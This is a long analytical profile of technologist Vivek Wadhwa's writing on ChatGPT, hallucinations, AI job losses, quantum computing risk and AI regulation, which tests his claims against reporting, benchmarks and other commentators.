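# Vivek Wadhwa on ChatGPT and generative AI

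## Who Vivek Wadhwa is and what he said about AI before ChatGPT

Vivek Wadhwa is an Indian-American technology entrepreneur, academic and columnist who lives in Silicon Valley. He had a career in software, then a second in research on immigration, engineering education and start-ups. Since December 2022 he has written about generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code), especially the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

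### Career and books

Wadhwa earned a degree in computing studies at the University of Canberra in 1974 and an MBA at New York University in 1986. At the investment bank CS First Boston, he led the development of tools that partly automated programming. The bank spun that work off in 1990 as Seer Technologies, with Wadhwa as chief technology officer, and he says on his website that he helped it grow into a $118 million public company. In 1997 he founded Relativity Technologies, a North Carolina company that made tools for modernising old business programs. He left in 2004 and moved into academic research.

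Little of that research concerned AI. In 2005, his team rejected the common claim that India and China graduated ten times as many engineers as the United States, because the comparison counted mechanics and trade-school graduates as engineers. The team later found that immigrants had founded more than one in four American technology start-ups between 1995 and 2005.

Some profiles still list Wadhwa's former academic posts as current. In 2017 he held a fellowship in engineering at Carnegie Mellon University and directed research at Duke University's engineering school. In May 2022, Worldwide Speakers Group's *Vivek Wadhwa* (2022) listed him as a distinguished fellow at both Carnegie Mellon and Harvard Law School's Labor and Worklife Program. He has since left both posts, according to Executive Speakers Bureau's *Vivek Wadhwa*, which introduces him as chief executive of Vionix Biosciences,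 a company working on medical diagnostics that use AI.

He has published five books: *The Immigrant Exodus* (2012), *Innovating Women* (2014), *The Driver in the Driverless Car* (2017), *Your Happiness Was Hacked* (2018) and *From Incremental to Exponential* (2020). For years he also wrote a syndicated column for the Washington Post.

### How a large language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments,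 the network predicts well enough to write. Software picks one of the likely next pieces, adds it to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text.

Nothing in this basic loop checks whether a sentence is true. After the words "the capital of Australia is", a well-trained model gives "Canberra" a high probability because the training text contains that fact many times. If a user asks for the date of an obscure court ruling, the training text may contain almost no information about it, but the network still computes probabilities and the software still picks a date. The resulting sentence is as fluent as a true one because grammar and tone are much easier to learn from text than a rare fact. A false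 statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Developers have reduced the problem by connecting models to search engines and training them to answer "I don't know", but they have not eliminated it.

Before ChatGPT, Wadhwa paid little attention to LLMs specifically. When the chatbot came out, he already had a general way of judging new technology, distrusted the companies that sell it, and had a low opinion of how intelligent AI was.

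### Three questions about any technology

Wadhwa's general approach comes from *The Driver in the Driverless Car*, which he wrote with the technology journalist Alex Salkever. The book is about "exponentially advancing technologies", a phrase quoted in getAbstract's review. The performance of such a technology keeps multiplying by the same factor over equal periods, so it improves faster than laws and habits can adapt. Something that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. A law that took five years to pass would apply to machines more than five times as powerful as the ones that prompted it.

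For every such technology the book poses three questions, which the description in OpenCourser's *The Driver in the Driverless Car* sets out. Can everyone gain from it to the same degree? What could go wrong, and what is there to win? Does it lead people towards autonomy or dependence? (The trade catalogue entry, Bookwire's *The Driver in the Driverless Car*, prints the last choice as "autonomy or independence", which is no choice at all. The getAbstract review has "autonomy versus reliance", so the catalogue is evidently wrong.)

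*The Driver in the Driverless Car with Vivek Wadhwa* (2017), a Carnegie Council podcast interview about the book, shows most clearly how Wadhwa used these questions. He put equal benefit first. He thought society could approach the abundance of *Star Trek* if the gains spread widely, but could end up like *Mad Max* if the gap between winners and losers kept widening. He expected automation to threaten almost every job that needs physical labour or knowledge, including the work of doctors and lawyers. He also expected energy and transport to become nearly free, so that people could live on far less paid work, perhaps ten hours a week. He left open how they would earn even that small income. He said something like a universal basic income was necessary, though not in the form Silicon Valley was promoting, and admitted he had no solution.

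He found it harder to weigh risk against reward, and gave gene editing as an example. Most parents would accept a pill that spared their child Huntington's disease, and probably one that also removed a family tendency to migraine, but they might then be offered one that added twenty IQ points. He had already called in the Washington Post for a moratorium on editing human genes, to slow the work without ending it. He saw a similar conflict in AI. A computer judge might treat people of different skin colours more fairly than human courts do, but AI "is not moral" and judges raw data without a human sense of right and wrong. He said he did not know where to draw the line, and put the question back to the interviewer.

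Wadhwa presented the three questions as an agenda for public debate, and they work as one. They aren't a pass-or-fail test for a technology, because the book has no rule for what to do when the answers conflict, as they do for the computer judge.

In the same interview, Wadhwa expected self-driving cars to be fully autonomous within two to four years, by 2021 at the latest. In August 2022, he cited driving as a simple everyday task at which AI still failed. Both statements were too strong, because Waymo, Google's sister company, had been carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix since 2020. But the change between them points to a weakness in exponential reasoning. Computing power can double on schedule while progress on the tasks people want it for, such as handling unexpected situations on the road, is much slower.

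### Regulating the technology companies

Wadhwa called for tighter rules on technology companies well before he wrote about chatbots. In 2017 he told Carnegie Council that the industry was "getting a free ride" and that manufacturers should be liable for the harm their products do. His collection *Ethics, law, and security* includes a 2016 column on laws that could not keep up with technology and a 2018 column demanding that Facebook be made to shut down WhatsApp until it had fixed the service. In March 2021 he and Tarun Wadhwa argued in Foreign Policy for international rules. According to the summary in Atlantic Council's *Tarun Wadhwa on why the world must find a way to govern* (2021), they pointed to treaties on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as proof that nations with different values can agree on limits. The precedents are real, but software is far easier to copy and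 hide than a chemical plant, which inspectors can look for.

### The bet against Musk

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Wadhwa backed a bet against Elon Musk's prediction on Twitter that computers would have human-level intelligence by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims made for AI, had drafted the bet for $100,000, and Wadhwa matched the sum. Other experts joined in, and the stake had reached $500,000 by the time Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000...*.

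Musk would win the bet only if AI passed three of five tests by 2029. Wadhwa's *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk*, in Dialogue, contrasts these tests with narrow skills such as chess or Go. One test is to watch a film and explain who the characters are and what motivates them, and another requires similar understanding of novels. The reprint by Wadhwa and Marcus, *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*, also describes a programming test, in which AI must write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without simply combining existing libraries. Another test is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a symbolic form for verification. Musk had not taken the bet when Wadhwa described it in Dialogue. The tests show what Wadhwa believed in 2022 better than his adjectives do, because they name particular things he doubted AI would do within seven years.

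### Unintelligent AI and the quantum threat

In August, Wadhwa and Mauritz Kop, then a fellow and visiting scholar at Stanford, wrote in *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Policy) that today's AI was "as self-aware as a paper clip". They described it as "little more than a brute, unintelligent system for automating decisions". They worried because governments and companies were putting such systems in charge of surveilling public spaces, monitoring social media and controlling lethal weapons, while no regulation restrained them and firms such as Google and Meta judged their own products. On this account, the danger depends on who uses the system and for what, so it would remain even if Musk's forecast never came true.

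Wadhwa and Kop wanted governments to act sooner on quantum computing than they had on AI. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each a 0 or a 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both, so two qubits can represent four sequences at once, and each additional qubit doubles the number. They inferred that a large enough quantum computer might try combinations fast enough to break encryption, exposing bank records, private messages and the passwords on every digital computer.

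That explanation is misleading. Representing all the sequences is not the same as testing them all, because reading out a quantum computer gives only one. The machine has an advantage only where someone has found an algorithm that makes wrong answers cancel out. Such an algorithm exists for public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic. The security specialist Schneier (2022) noted in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* that a working quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman at every useful key size. Against a cipher with a single secret key, the best general attack cuts the number of steps only to its square root, and doubling the key length restores the lost security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Policymakers Need to Know About Quantum Computing* draws the same distinction, saying that such machines might break all public-key encryption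 but would only reduce the value of private-key encryption. Wadhwa and Kop's central warning therefore holds, but in a narrower form than they gave it. The threat was also not imminent, as Schneier called the quantum computers of 2022 "toy prototypes" and placed a useful one "somewhere between a few years away and impossible".

Wadhwa and Kop also thought that quantum computers could speed up the training of AI. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3, an LLM that preceded ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters, and that models would need trillions before "today's dumb AI" could become smart. Two years later Wadhwa was telling investors to look beyond LLMs. For quantum technology, he and Kop proposed controls on developers, users and exports, and tight, Cold War-style protection of patents and trade secrets. They wrote about combining quantum computing and AI again in Fortune in May 2023.

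The article hardly argues for the ranking in its headline. Wadhwa and Kop write that quantum computing is "even more powerful" than AI and could "wreak havoc", especially when combined with AI, but they never directly compare the dangers of the two.

### The Next Web's reply

Within days, *Counterpoint* (2022), published by the technology news site The Next Web, made the same comparison and concluded that AI was the greater danger because it was more accessible. The article agreed that quantum computing might threaten humanity and needed some regulation. But anyone with an internet connection and enough determination can build and deploy an AI model, whereas a quantum computer costs millions or even billions of dollars. The article compared AI to a knife and quantum computing to nuclear fusion. AI was also already doing harm through biased algorithms in hiring, health care and policing, while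 the harm from quantum computers was hypothetical.

The point about present harm is sound, and Wadhwa and Kop's own list of what unregulated AI had done provides much of the evidence for it. The argument from access is only partly right. Plenty of people could use AI or train a small model in 2022, but very few organisations could afford to train anything on the scale of GPT-3. A high price also doesn't remove Wadhwa and Kop's most concrete fear, that of a hostile government with a code-breaking machine, because a government can afford one and needs only one.

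On encryption, The Next Web replied that the world was already taking steps against quantum code-breaking. That was true, but it somewhat understated the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Are We Ready for the Quantum Age?* recounts that a 2022 White House memorandum gave American government bodies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. An adversary can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The reply also claimed, without evidence, that quantum laboratories in the United States already faced much stricter regulation than AI developers, and that quantum computers would help free AI from its dependence on huge quantities of bad data. The second claim is as speculative as Wadhwa and Kop's own hopes for quantum-trained AI.

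The reply was therefore stronger on which technology deserved attention first in 2022, and Wadhwa's own priorities later moved the same way. In his farewell column for Dialogue, *I’m saying farewell. AI is getting started* (2026), he described AI that finds and exploits security flaws as the immediate threat and did not mention quantum computers.

### Where he has written since

Wadhwa's commentary on generative AI has appeared mainly in three places. Fortune, which files his work under "Commentary", published his first column on chatbots on 23 December 2022. Fortune's *Vivek Wadhwa* lists fifteen pieces dated August 2023 to May 2025. Only four have AI in the headline, and many of the others are about immigration, India or American politics. Dialogue, a management journal, ran his technology column for ten years. The Hindustan Times, an Indian daily, has published him more recently. In July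 2026 it also printed *Become creators, not just consumers of tech*, in which the engineer Vinod Dham disputed Wadhwa's case for small models.

These short pieces are good evidence of what Wadhwa thought on a given date, but much weaker evidence that he was right. His farewell column in Dialogue covers AI-driven hacking, careless security in Californian businesses, the Indian government's reliance on WhatsApp and the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic in about 500 words, without citing a source. His research on engineers and immigrant founders rested on data that other scholars could examine, whereas in his columns he offers his judgement and sometimes an anecdote. He also has a commercial interest in some of what he recommends, since Vionix builds specialised AI for medicine. The claims worth checking are those that include a date or a mechanism, such as his forecast about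 self-driving cars, unlike his hope in the farewell column "that the gains will exceed the losses".

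## December 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT's false answers and the threat to jobs

In *Artificial intelligence chatbots*, published in Fortune about three weeks after ChatGPT's public release, Wadhwa (2022) called such systems the most significant breakthrough of the year, ahead of nuclear fusion. He wrote that they could answer customers' routine questions, summarise research papers and suggest ideas to scientists. He opened the article by citing the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, who had ranked ChatGPT with the printing press, electricity, the wheel and fire. A few paragraphs later, Wadhwa named Summers among the experts fooled by ChatGPT's realistic answers.

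He also listed possible misuses of ChatGPT, and wrongly included creating deepfake video and audio by synthesising faces and voices. In December 2022, ChatGPT produced only text.

Others had already warned that chatbots were unreliable. Gary Marcus, Wadhwa's partner in the bet against Musk, cited a chatbot's claim that crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. In November, Meta had withdrawn its chatbot Galactica after three days over fears of political and scientific misinformation. Wadhwa admitted he hadn't taken the warnings seriously until he saw false answers about his own family.

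### The invented families

Wadhwa's son Vineet had asked "a version of OpenAI's GPT technologies" for interesting details about Wadhwa and his family. According to the answer, Wadhwa was married to Ritu, a Microsoft executive with a Berkeley degree, and had three children, whose education and employers it listed. In fact, his wife, Tavinder, had died of cancer three years earlier, and he has two sons. When he ran the query again, he got several different answers, including one that listed another wife, also a technology executive, and a son and a daughter.

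Wadhwa asked where the AI had "gathered" this misinformation and concluded that there was no way to find out. But the AI may not have had a false source, because a spouse in technology with a good degree is a likely continuation of a biography like his. The changing answers fit this explanation, since a system that picks among plausible continuations will produce a new family on each run, while one that had copied a mistaken web page would probably have repeated the same mistake.

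A better documented case from the following spring shows the same process. In *Errors From ChatGPT*, Lin (2023), a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, published his exchange with the chatbot about his own career. ChatGPT cited testimony he had never given, with an official Senate hearing number that belonged to a hearing on cosmetics. The citation was plausible enough that Lin had to ask himself whether he had testified. This supports Wadhwa's main worry, that readers have no easy way to notice chatbots' mistakes.

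### The black box

Wadhwa blamed the invented families on "a deep flaw with all machine learning technologies". He wrote that these technologies imitate the brain's neural networks in a limited and imperfect way. A network may have billions of parameters, which its developers can identify only by their position, so not even the designer knows exactly how the trained system works. Such a system is usually called a black box, because people can see its outputs but cannot readily trace the reasons for them.

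"All machine learning" is too broad, because it includes small decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read. The description was fair for LLMs in 2022, and much of it still is. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to reach, and that his team was moving away from that goal towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. But the team was making progress at translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools, though they weren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence. So Wadhwa's claim that no designer knows "exactly" how a network works has held up, but his stronger claim, that there is no way to trace an answer, is less well supported than it was.

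Opacity is also a poor explanation for Ritu, the invented wife. A model that engineers understood completely would still give false answers if they had trained it to answer every question. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), in which the AI comparison firm Artificial Analysis introduced a test of factual recall, gives a more direct cause. Most tests reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones, so developers have an incentive to build models that always try to answer. Opacity matters more for correcting such errors, because no single parameter holds the false marriage for engineers to find and delete.

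### How much of the column is Wadhwa's

Near the end of the article, Wadhwa disclosed that ChatGPT had written more than 70% of it from his notes and queries, "so not even journalism jobs are safe". He didn't publish the notes or the raw output, so readers can't check the figure or tell which sentences ChatGPT wrote. Fortune's byline names only Wadhwa, but the copy on his website, *Artificial intelligence chatbots* (2022), also credits Salkever and Amla.

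The facts about Wadhwa's family must have come from him, but almost anything else in the column could be ChatGPT's wording. That includes the mistake about deepfakes, which is the kind of fluent error the column warns about. It is safest to read the column as claims Wadhwa was willing to publish under his name, and to put little weight on single words. For example, "decimating", the column's verb for what AI would do to jobs, may not be his. The black-box passage can more safely be attributed to him, because he used it again in Dialogue with few changes.

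The disclosure shows that in 2022 a chatbot could already draft most of a short opinion piece, which was new and reasonably alarming. But Wadhwa still chose the subject, supplied the only original material and put his name to the result. ChatGPT replaced some hours of drafting. Whether anyone loses a job as a result depends on whether publishers use the saved time to employ fewer writers or to publish more, and one column isn't enough evidence to tell.

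### "ChatGPT is a liar unleashed"

Wadhwa retold the family story in *ChatGPT is a liar unleashed*, a column for the managers who read Dialogue. The undated column is probably from the second half of 2023. In it, he wrote that his wife had died four years earlier, compared with three in Fortune. The column also appears eleven places before his 2026 farewell in Dialogue's list of his columns, which implies about the same date if he wrote one a quarter.

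In Fortune, Vineet had used an unnamed version of GPT, but in Dialogue, ChatGPT invented both wives. Wadhwa complained that ChatGPT ignored his "trivially searchable" biography, but the original ChatGPT didn't search the web.

His forecast changed much more. In Fortune he had written that the weaknesses "will surely be addressed over the next few years" as the technology advanced exponentially. In Dialogue he objected to developers who brushed off errors as "works in progress", and suggested that this "might be the most fundamental falsehood of all". According to the line under the headline, readers should not expect chatbots to learn from their mistakes. He offered almost no new evidence for this change. He reused the examples of the wives and the porcelain, and the main addition was a statement by ChatGPT.

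Wadhwa asked ChatGPT to explore its flaws "in the style of Vivek Wadhwa". It replied that ChatGPT lacks the capacity for self-correction and fails to acknowledge its errors. "At least it got that right," he commented, and he called the bot more honest than its developers. The reply is weak evidence of those flaws, because he had asked for a critique in his own style and received one that resembled his own. An LLM's description of itself also comes from the same process as its description of his marriage, so it is equally worthless without checking.

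The reply was also partly false. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog on academic publishing, printed an exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT for the source of a study it had cited. ChatGPT apologized and admitted that it could find no such study. When Lin asked about an article he had never written, ChatGPT partly withdrew the citation, then cited another article that didn't exist, with a volume and page numbers in a real journal.

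Wadhwa was right, more narrowly, that a chatbot of that kind doesn't learn from a mistake as a person does. During a conversation, a user's correction becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next words, so it can change the next answer. But the correction doesn't change the model's parameters, and a new conversation starts without it. The chatbot's developers can still train a better version, which was the improvement Wadhwa doubted.

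### Whether "liar" is the right word

Wadhwa compared chatbots to the politics of "alternative facts", the phrase Donald Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway made famous, and wrote that the most prolific liars were now more likely to be algorithms than people. The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that a lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement the speaker knows to be false and makes to deceive. Nothing in the invented families suggests that the model had the right answer and hid it.

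In The Markup's interview *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan proposed the word "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech that aims to persuade without regard for whether it is true. He thought this matched ChatGPT, which often produces true statements as a side effect of producing plausible ones. The term describes how ChatGPT works better than "lie" does, although it still implies that the software has an aim.

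The best defence of Wadhwa's word "liar" is practical. Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, agreed that LLMs have no intentions, and called them "fancy matrix arithmetic". But new users expected a computer to be accurate, and Willison, a software developer, thought a blunt warning would protect them better than a discussion of terminology. Wadhwa had the same purpose, and "liar" is an effective warning to managers who were letting ChatGPT work unchecked. But it suggests the wrong remedy, because it implies that the model knows the truth and needs a reason to tell it. A model that lacks the fact needs a way to look it up or training to decline the question.

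### Whether false answers have become rarer

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched a test that measures how often models decline to answer. It began with 6,000 difficult questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, though only 20% of its responses were false. The rate shows how a model responds when it doesn't have the answer, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false.

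In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Yet according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Astra came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still seldom decline the ones it can't answer.

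Hallucination rates have fallen sharply but unevenly. In November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate then fell by 38 percentage points between two versions of Google's Gemini 3. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in October.

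Hallucination rates also depend on who defines the measure. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, and Fortune (2026) found that the company changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, so the two organizations can't be measuring the same thing. None of these figures gives the chance that a chatbot today would invent a wife for Wadhwa, since one with web search could look up his biography.

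On this evidence, his Fortune forecast was closer to the truth than his Dialogue one. Developers did improve their systems, in some cases dramatically, but "surely" was too confident and exponential progress was the wrong reason. Artificial Analysis found in 2025 that greater knowledge did not guarantee a lower hallucination rate, so developers have to work on restraint in answering separately. In September 2023, Marcus made a more careful prediction in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* He expected GPT-5 and GPT-6 to keep hallucinating if they were just bigger versions trained on more data. They did, but the prediction is hard to score because developers changed much more than size.

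### The threat to jobs

In the Fortune column, Wadhwa expected job losses to be a greater problem than misinformation. He predicted that AI would decimate jobs in data entry, customer service, data analysis, manufacturing and transportation, but gave no numbers, dates or argument for these five. By 2026 he considered cybersecurity more urgent than either job losses or misinformation.

The list may have come from ChatGPT. Seven weeks later, Pringle (2023) asked the chatbot the same question in a Fortune article, *We asked ChatGPT which jobs it thinks it will replace*. Its answer included data entry and processing, customer service, translation and report writing, and mentioned that manufacturing had been automating for decades. The overlap may be because Wadhwa used ChatGPT, or because these were the standard examples in writing about automation, which Wadhwa had read and ChatGPT had been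 trained on. Either way, the list reflects common opinion in 2022 more than any analysis of what LLMs could do.

His two complaints also seem to conflict, since unreliable chatbots would be poor replacements for workers. The Dialogue column suggests an explanation, which Wadhwa didn't develop, when it says that some businesses were already using ChatGPT "often unchecked, to save on labour costs". An employer may accept worse work if it is cheap enough, particularly when customers suffer the consequences of the errors.

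Of the occupations Wadhwa named, LLMs affect office work more directly than manufacturing or transportation, so his case was stronger for office work. Data entry, customer service and data analysis consist largely of reading and producing text and figures, and Artificial Analysis now tests models on all three. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of routine tasks in simulated business software. Manufacturing also needs machines that can handle objects. Language models have begun to help there, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on an early test of how well such models plan and act in the physical world, but that test doesn't measure how many factory jobs are lost. Transportation depends mainly on self-driving vehicles, which were advancing before ChatGPT and which Wadhwa had predicted far too early.

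Employment figures partly fit that division. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. Axios covered the report in "1m+ missing jobs".

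The report can identify AI only as a possible cause. The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and an extended trend line, so it depends on the years used to draw the line. It also includes the effects of everything else that has slowed hiring since the pandemic, such as higher interest rates or overhiring in 2021. A total for all white-collar work doesn't show what happened to data-entry clerks or customer-service agents, and 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere don't show that factories or haulage firms were hiring. The figures are consistent with Wadhwa's warning about office jobs, but "decimating" is a stronger word than they support.

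Job counts would also not show a fall in pay, which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey told Fortune (2023) that February he expected ChatGPT to cause by letting more people compete for the same work. He compared this to Uber, which increased demand for drivers while lowering their wages by about 10%. Wadhwa's list leaves out the possibility that an occupation could keep all its workers but pay them less.

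Wadhwa's proposals for dealing with lost work became more modest over the years. In 2017 he told Carnegie Council that joblessness could lead to a society built around giving back, in which people cared for the elderly and shared music and knowledge. In the 2022 column he asked only for strong regulation, broad sharing of AI's benefits and support for workers who lose out. In "Disruption just got more disruptive", a Dialogue column probably from early 2024, he turned to leaders, under the line "Leaders must be ready to change. Many are not."

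## 2023: rules for AI and the power of Silicon Valley

Wadhwa's December 2022 column in Fortune discussed regulation in only one sentence, which said "we need strong guardrails and tight regulations" to keep AI responsible and in line with human values. "Guardrails" is Wadhwa's usual word for legal and technical limits on what AI systems may do. The Hindustan Times ran the column in India the same day under the headline *AI needs guardrails, and tight regulations* (2022).

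Wadhwa didn't say which systems the rules should cover, what they should require, who should enforce them or how to punish a company that broke them. He may have wanted governments to license ChatGPT, ban some uses of it, or give people a right to correct false statements about themselves. His invented family would most obviously justify the last of these. He returned to the subject in two 2023 Fortune articles, written with different co-authors, that are not very consistent with each other.

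### Responsible research and the timing of rules

Despite its title, the May article *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world* (Kop and Wadhwa, 2023) is mostly about quantum technology. Kop and Wadhwa never explain how such a hybrid would take over the world, and they mention AI mainly as a warning, calling early rules to protect people's rights and safety "an opportunity we missed in the fields of A.I ...". That judgment was premature for AI, because ChatGPT was less than six months old and European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

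Kop and Wadhwa wanted quantum developers to follow Responsible Research and Innovation, an approach that gives ethics, the environment and public involvement as much weight as scientific brilliance and profit. They name its four principles without defining them. A company building a chatbot for patients shows roughly what each one asks:

- **Anticipation:** before launch, the developers work out what could happen if the chatbot gets a dose wrong.
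- **Inclusivity:** they consult patients and nurses as well as engineers and investors.
- **Reflexivity:** they question their own assumptions and interests, such as whether they prefer confident answers because those keep people using the product.
- **Responsiveness:** they change or withdraw the chatbot when they learn that it is doing harm.

A company could go through all four steps and still release a dangerous product, because the principles contain no penalty. Kop and Wadhwa saw them as a complement to "hard laws", with certification before use and audits throughout a system's life.

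Kop and Wadhwa also raise the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of timing the regulation of a new technology. Early on, a government can easily change the technology's course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and it is hard to change. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, few businesses relied on language models, so a rule against making up facts about private individuals would have disrupted very little, but few lawmakers would have seen the need for one. By mid-2023 the need was obvious, and companies were already building products on models that tried to answer everything. Kop and Wadhwa don't solve the dilemma, though regular audits would give regulators a chance to correct a rule they had written too early.

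It is unclear how much of this is Wadhwa's own thinking. Stanford's law school lists Kop and Wadhwa's article as Kop's, "with Vivek Wadhwa", and the framework came from a Stanford-led research group. The two also hoped that quantum policy would produce "several strong national champions". Four months later, Wadhwa called for an end to the dominance of America's strongest technology companies.

### The case against Silicon Valley's leaders

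In September Wadhwa turned from the rules for AI to the people building it. Wadhwa and Gupta (2023), in *Silicon Valley’s elites can’t be trusted with the future of AI*, argue that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his peers are the wrong people to lead. Profit drives them, they know little about how most of the world lives, and they often have "a serious god complex". (Vinita Gupta is an Indian-American entrepreneur who took her own company public.)

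The evidence for these charges is thin. To support the charge about profit, Wadhwa and Gupta cite Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who had distanced himself from it over its commercial motives. But Musk was not a neutral source, because he had announced a rival AI company that July. For the charge of ignorance, they rely on a remark Altman had made about India, and they offer no separate evidence of a god complex.

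Their argument about market power is better, because it doesn't depend on the character of Silicon Valley's executives. Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated online shopping, advertising and information. Wadhwa and Gupta thought the same was starting to happen in AI, where the chips used to train models were scarce and large companies were lobbying for regulation that start-ups couldn't afford to follow. University researchers lacked the computing infrastructure that had put Google and Meta ahead.

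### What Altman said in Delhi

Wadhwa and Gupta open by saying that Altman told a large Indian audience in January 2023 that the country "was not capable of building a ChatGPT", but both the date and the paraphrase are wrong.

Altman spoke in New Delhi on Wednesday 7 June 2023, at an event hosted by the Economic Times. Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*, reported on the event that day, and Soni (2024), in *Is Sam Altman Wrong About India's AI Capabilities?*, gives the same date for the remark. Zee News put it on a Thursday, but no report from the time supports a January date. The mistake matters a little because Wadhwa and Gupta say India landed its Chandrayaan-3 spacecraft on the Moon eight months after Altman's remark, when the gap was actually eleven weeks. By January 2025, in Hindustan Times' *Breaking myths about India’s AI capabilities*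 (2025), Wadhwa was dating the remark to "last June", the right month but a year late.

The question came from Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google in India. According to Business Today's *Anand Mahindra defends OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s statement on India* (2023), he asked where an Indian team of "three super-smart engineers", with $10 million each rather than $100 million, could build something substantial in AI. Altman replied, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", which are large general-purpose models on which many applications can be built. He added that they shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

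So Altman was talking about a small team with a small budget, and his answer would have applied equally to such a team in the United States. Zee News printed the question without the budget, and C. P. Gurnani, then chief executive of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, tweeted that Altman had called it hopeless for Indian companies to compete. Dixit (2023), in *'Taken out of context'*, reported on 10 June that Gurnani answered "Point taken" when Altman pointed to the $10 million budget.

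Wadhwa and Gupta knew about the clarification, but they called the original remark a Freudian slip and wrote that Altman had "recanted". He hadn't, because he repeated that $10 million would not be enough. Wadhwa and Gupta themselves put the cost of training at "tens of millions of dollars for each model version", which supports him. In February 2025, Storyboard18 quoted Altman as still thinking that it was expensive to stay at the frontier. The exchange is poor evidence that he thought Indians incapable, though a critic could fairly say that he was dismissive or had an interest in discouraging competitors.

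According to Phartiyal, Altman said at the same event that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea". He had public services such as health care in mind. Wadhwa and Gupta were about to propose something far larger, but Altman wasn't opposed to the principle behind their plan.

### A public model and a public training cloud

Wadhwa and Gupta wanted India to break Silicon Valley's dominance by building a rival and giving it away. They didn't propose splitting up any company or limiting what it could sell.

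India would first train its own large foundation model on data that was in the public domain or used with its owners' permission. It would give less weight to social media, much of which they considered toxic, and include a wider range of world views than OpenAI had. Anyone could then inspect, use and improve the model, as programmers do with the Linux operating system.

The most original part of the article is its proposal that India also build a huge computing centre and rent it out at cost to start-ups and scientists anywhere. This would directly address the shortage of computing power, since a free model wouldn't help researchers who couldn't afford to train their own. Wadhwa and Gupta compared the centre to large telescopes, whose operators give observing time to astronomers from around the world and keep a small share for themselves.

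Their claims about transparency are weaker. They wrote that it was now "largely possible" to see inside neural networks, nine months after Wadhwa had described them as black boxes. Publishing the training data would let outsiders look for bias and stolen material, and publishing the parameters would let them run and test the model, but neither would explain why the model gave a particular answer.

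Wadhwa made the same case to managers in "India's next moonshot", a Dialogue column that Duke CE, an executive-education company, has also published. His example was the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the government-run system through which Indians send money between bank accounts by phone. It had 300 million users, and large technology companies had to adopt its standard instead of imposing their own. UPI is a good precedent for open access but a poor one for breaking dominance, because apps owned by Walmart and Google came to handle most of its payments. Wadhwa also wrote that the code of models "such as ChatGPT" was an open book, but OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's code. He and Gupta had used a better example in Fortune, Meta's Llama, whose parameters were in circulation.

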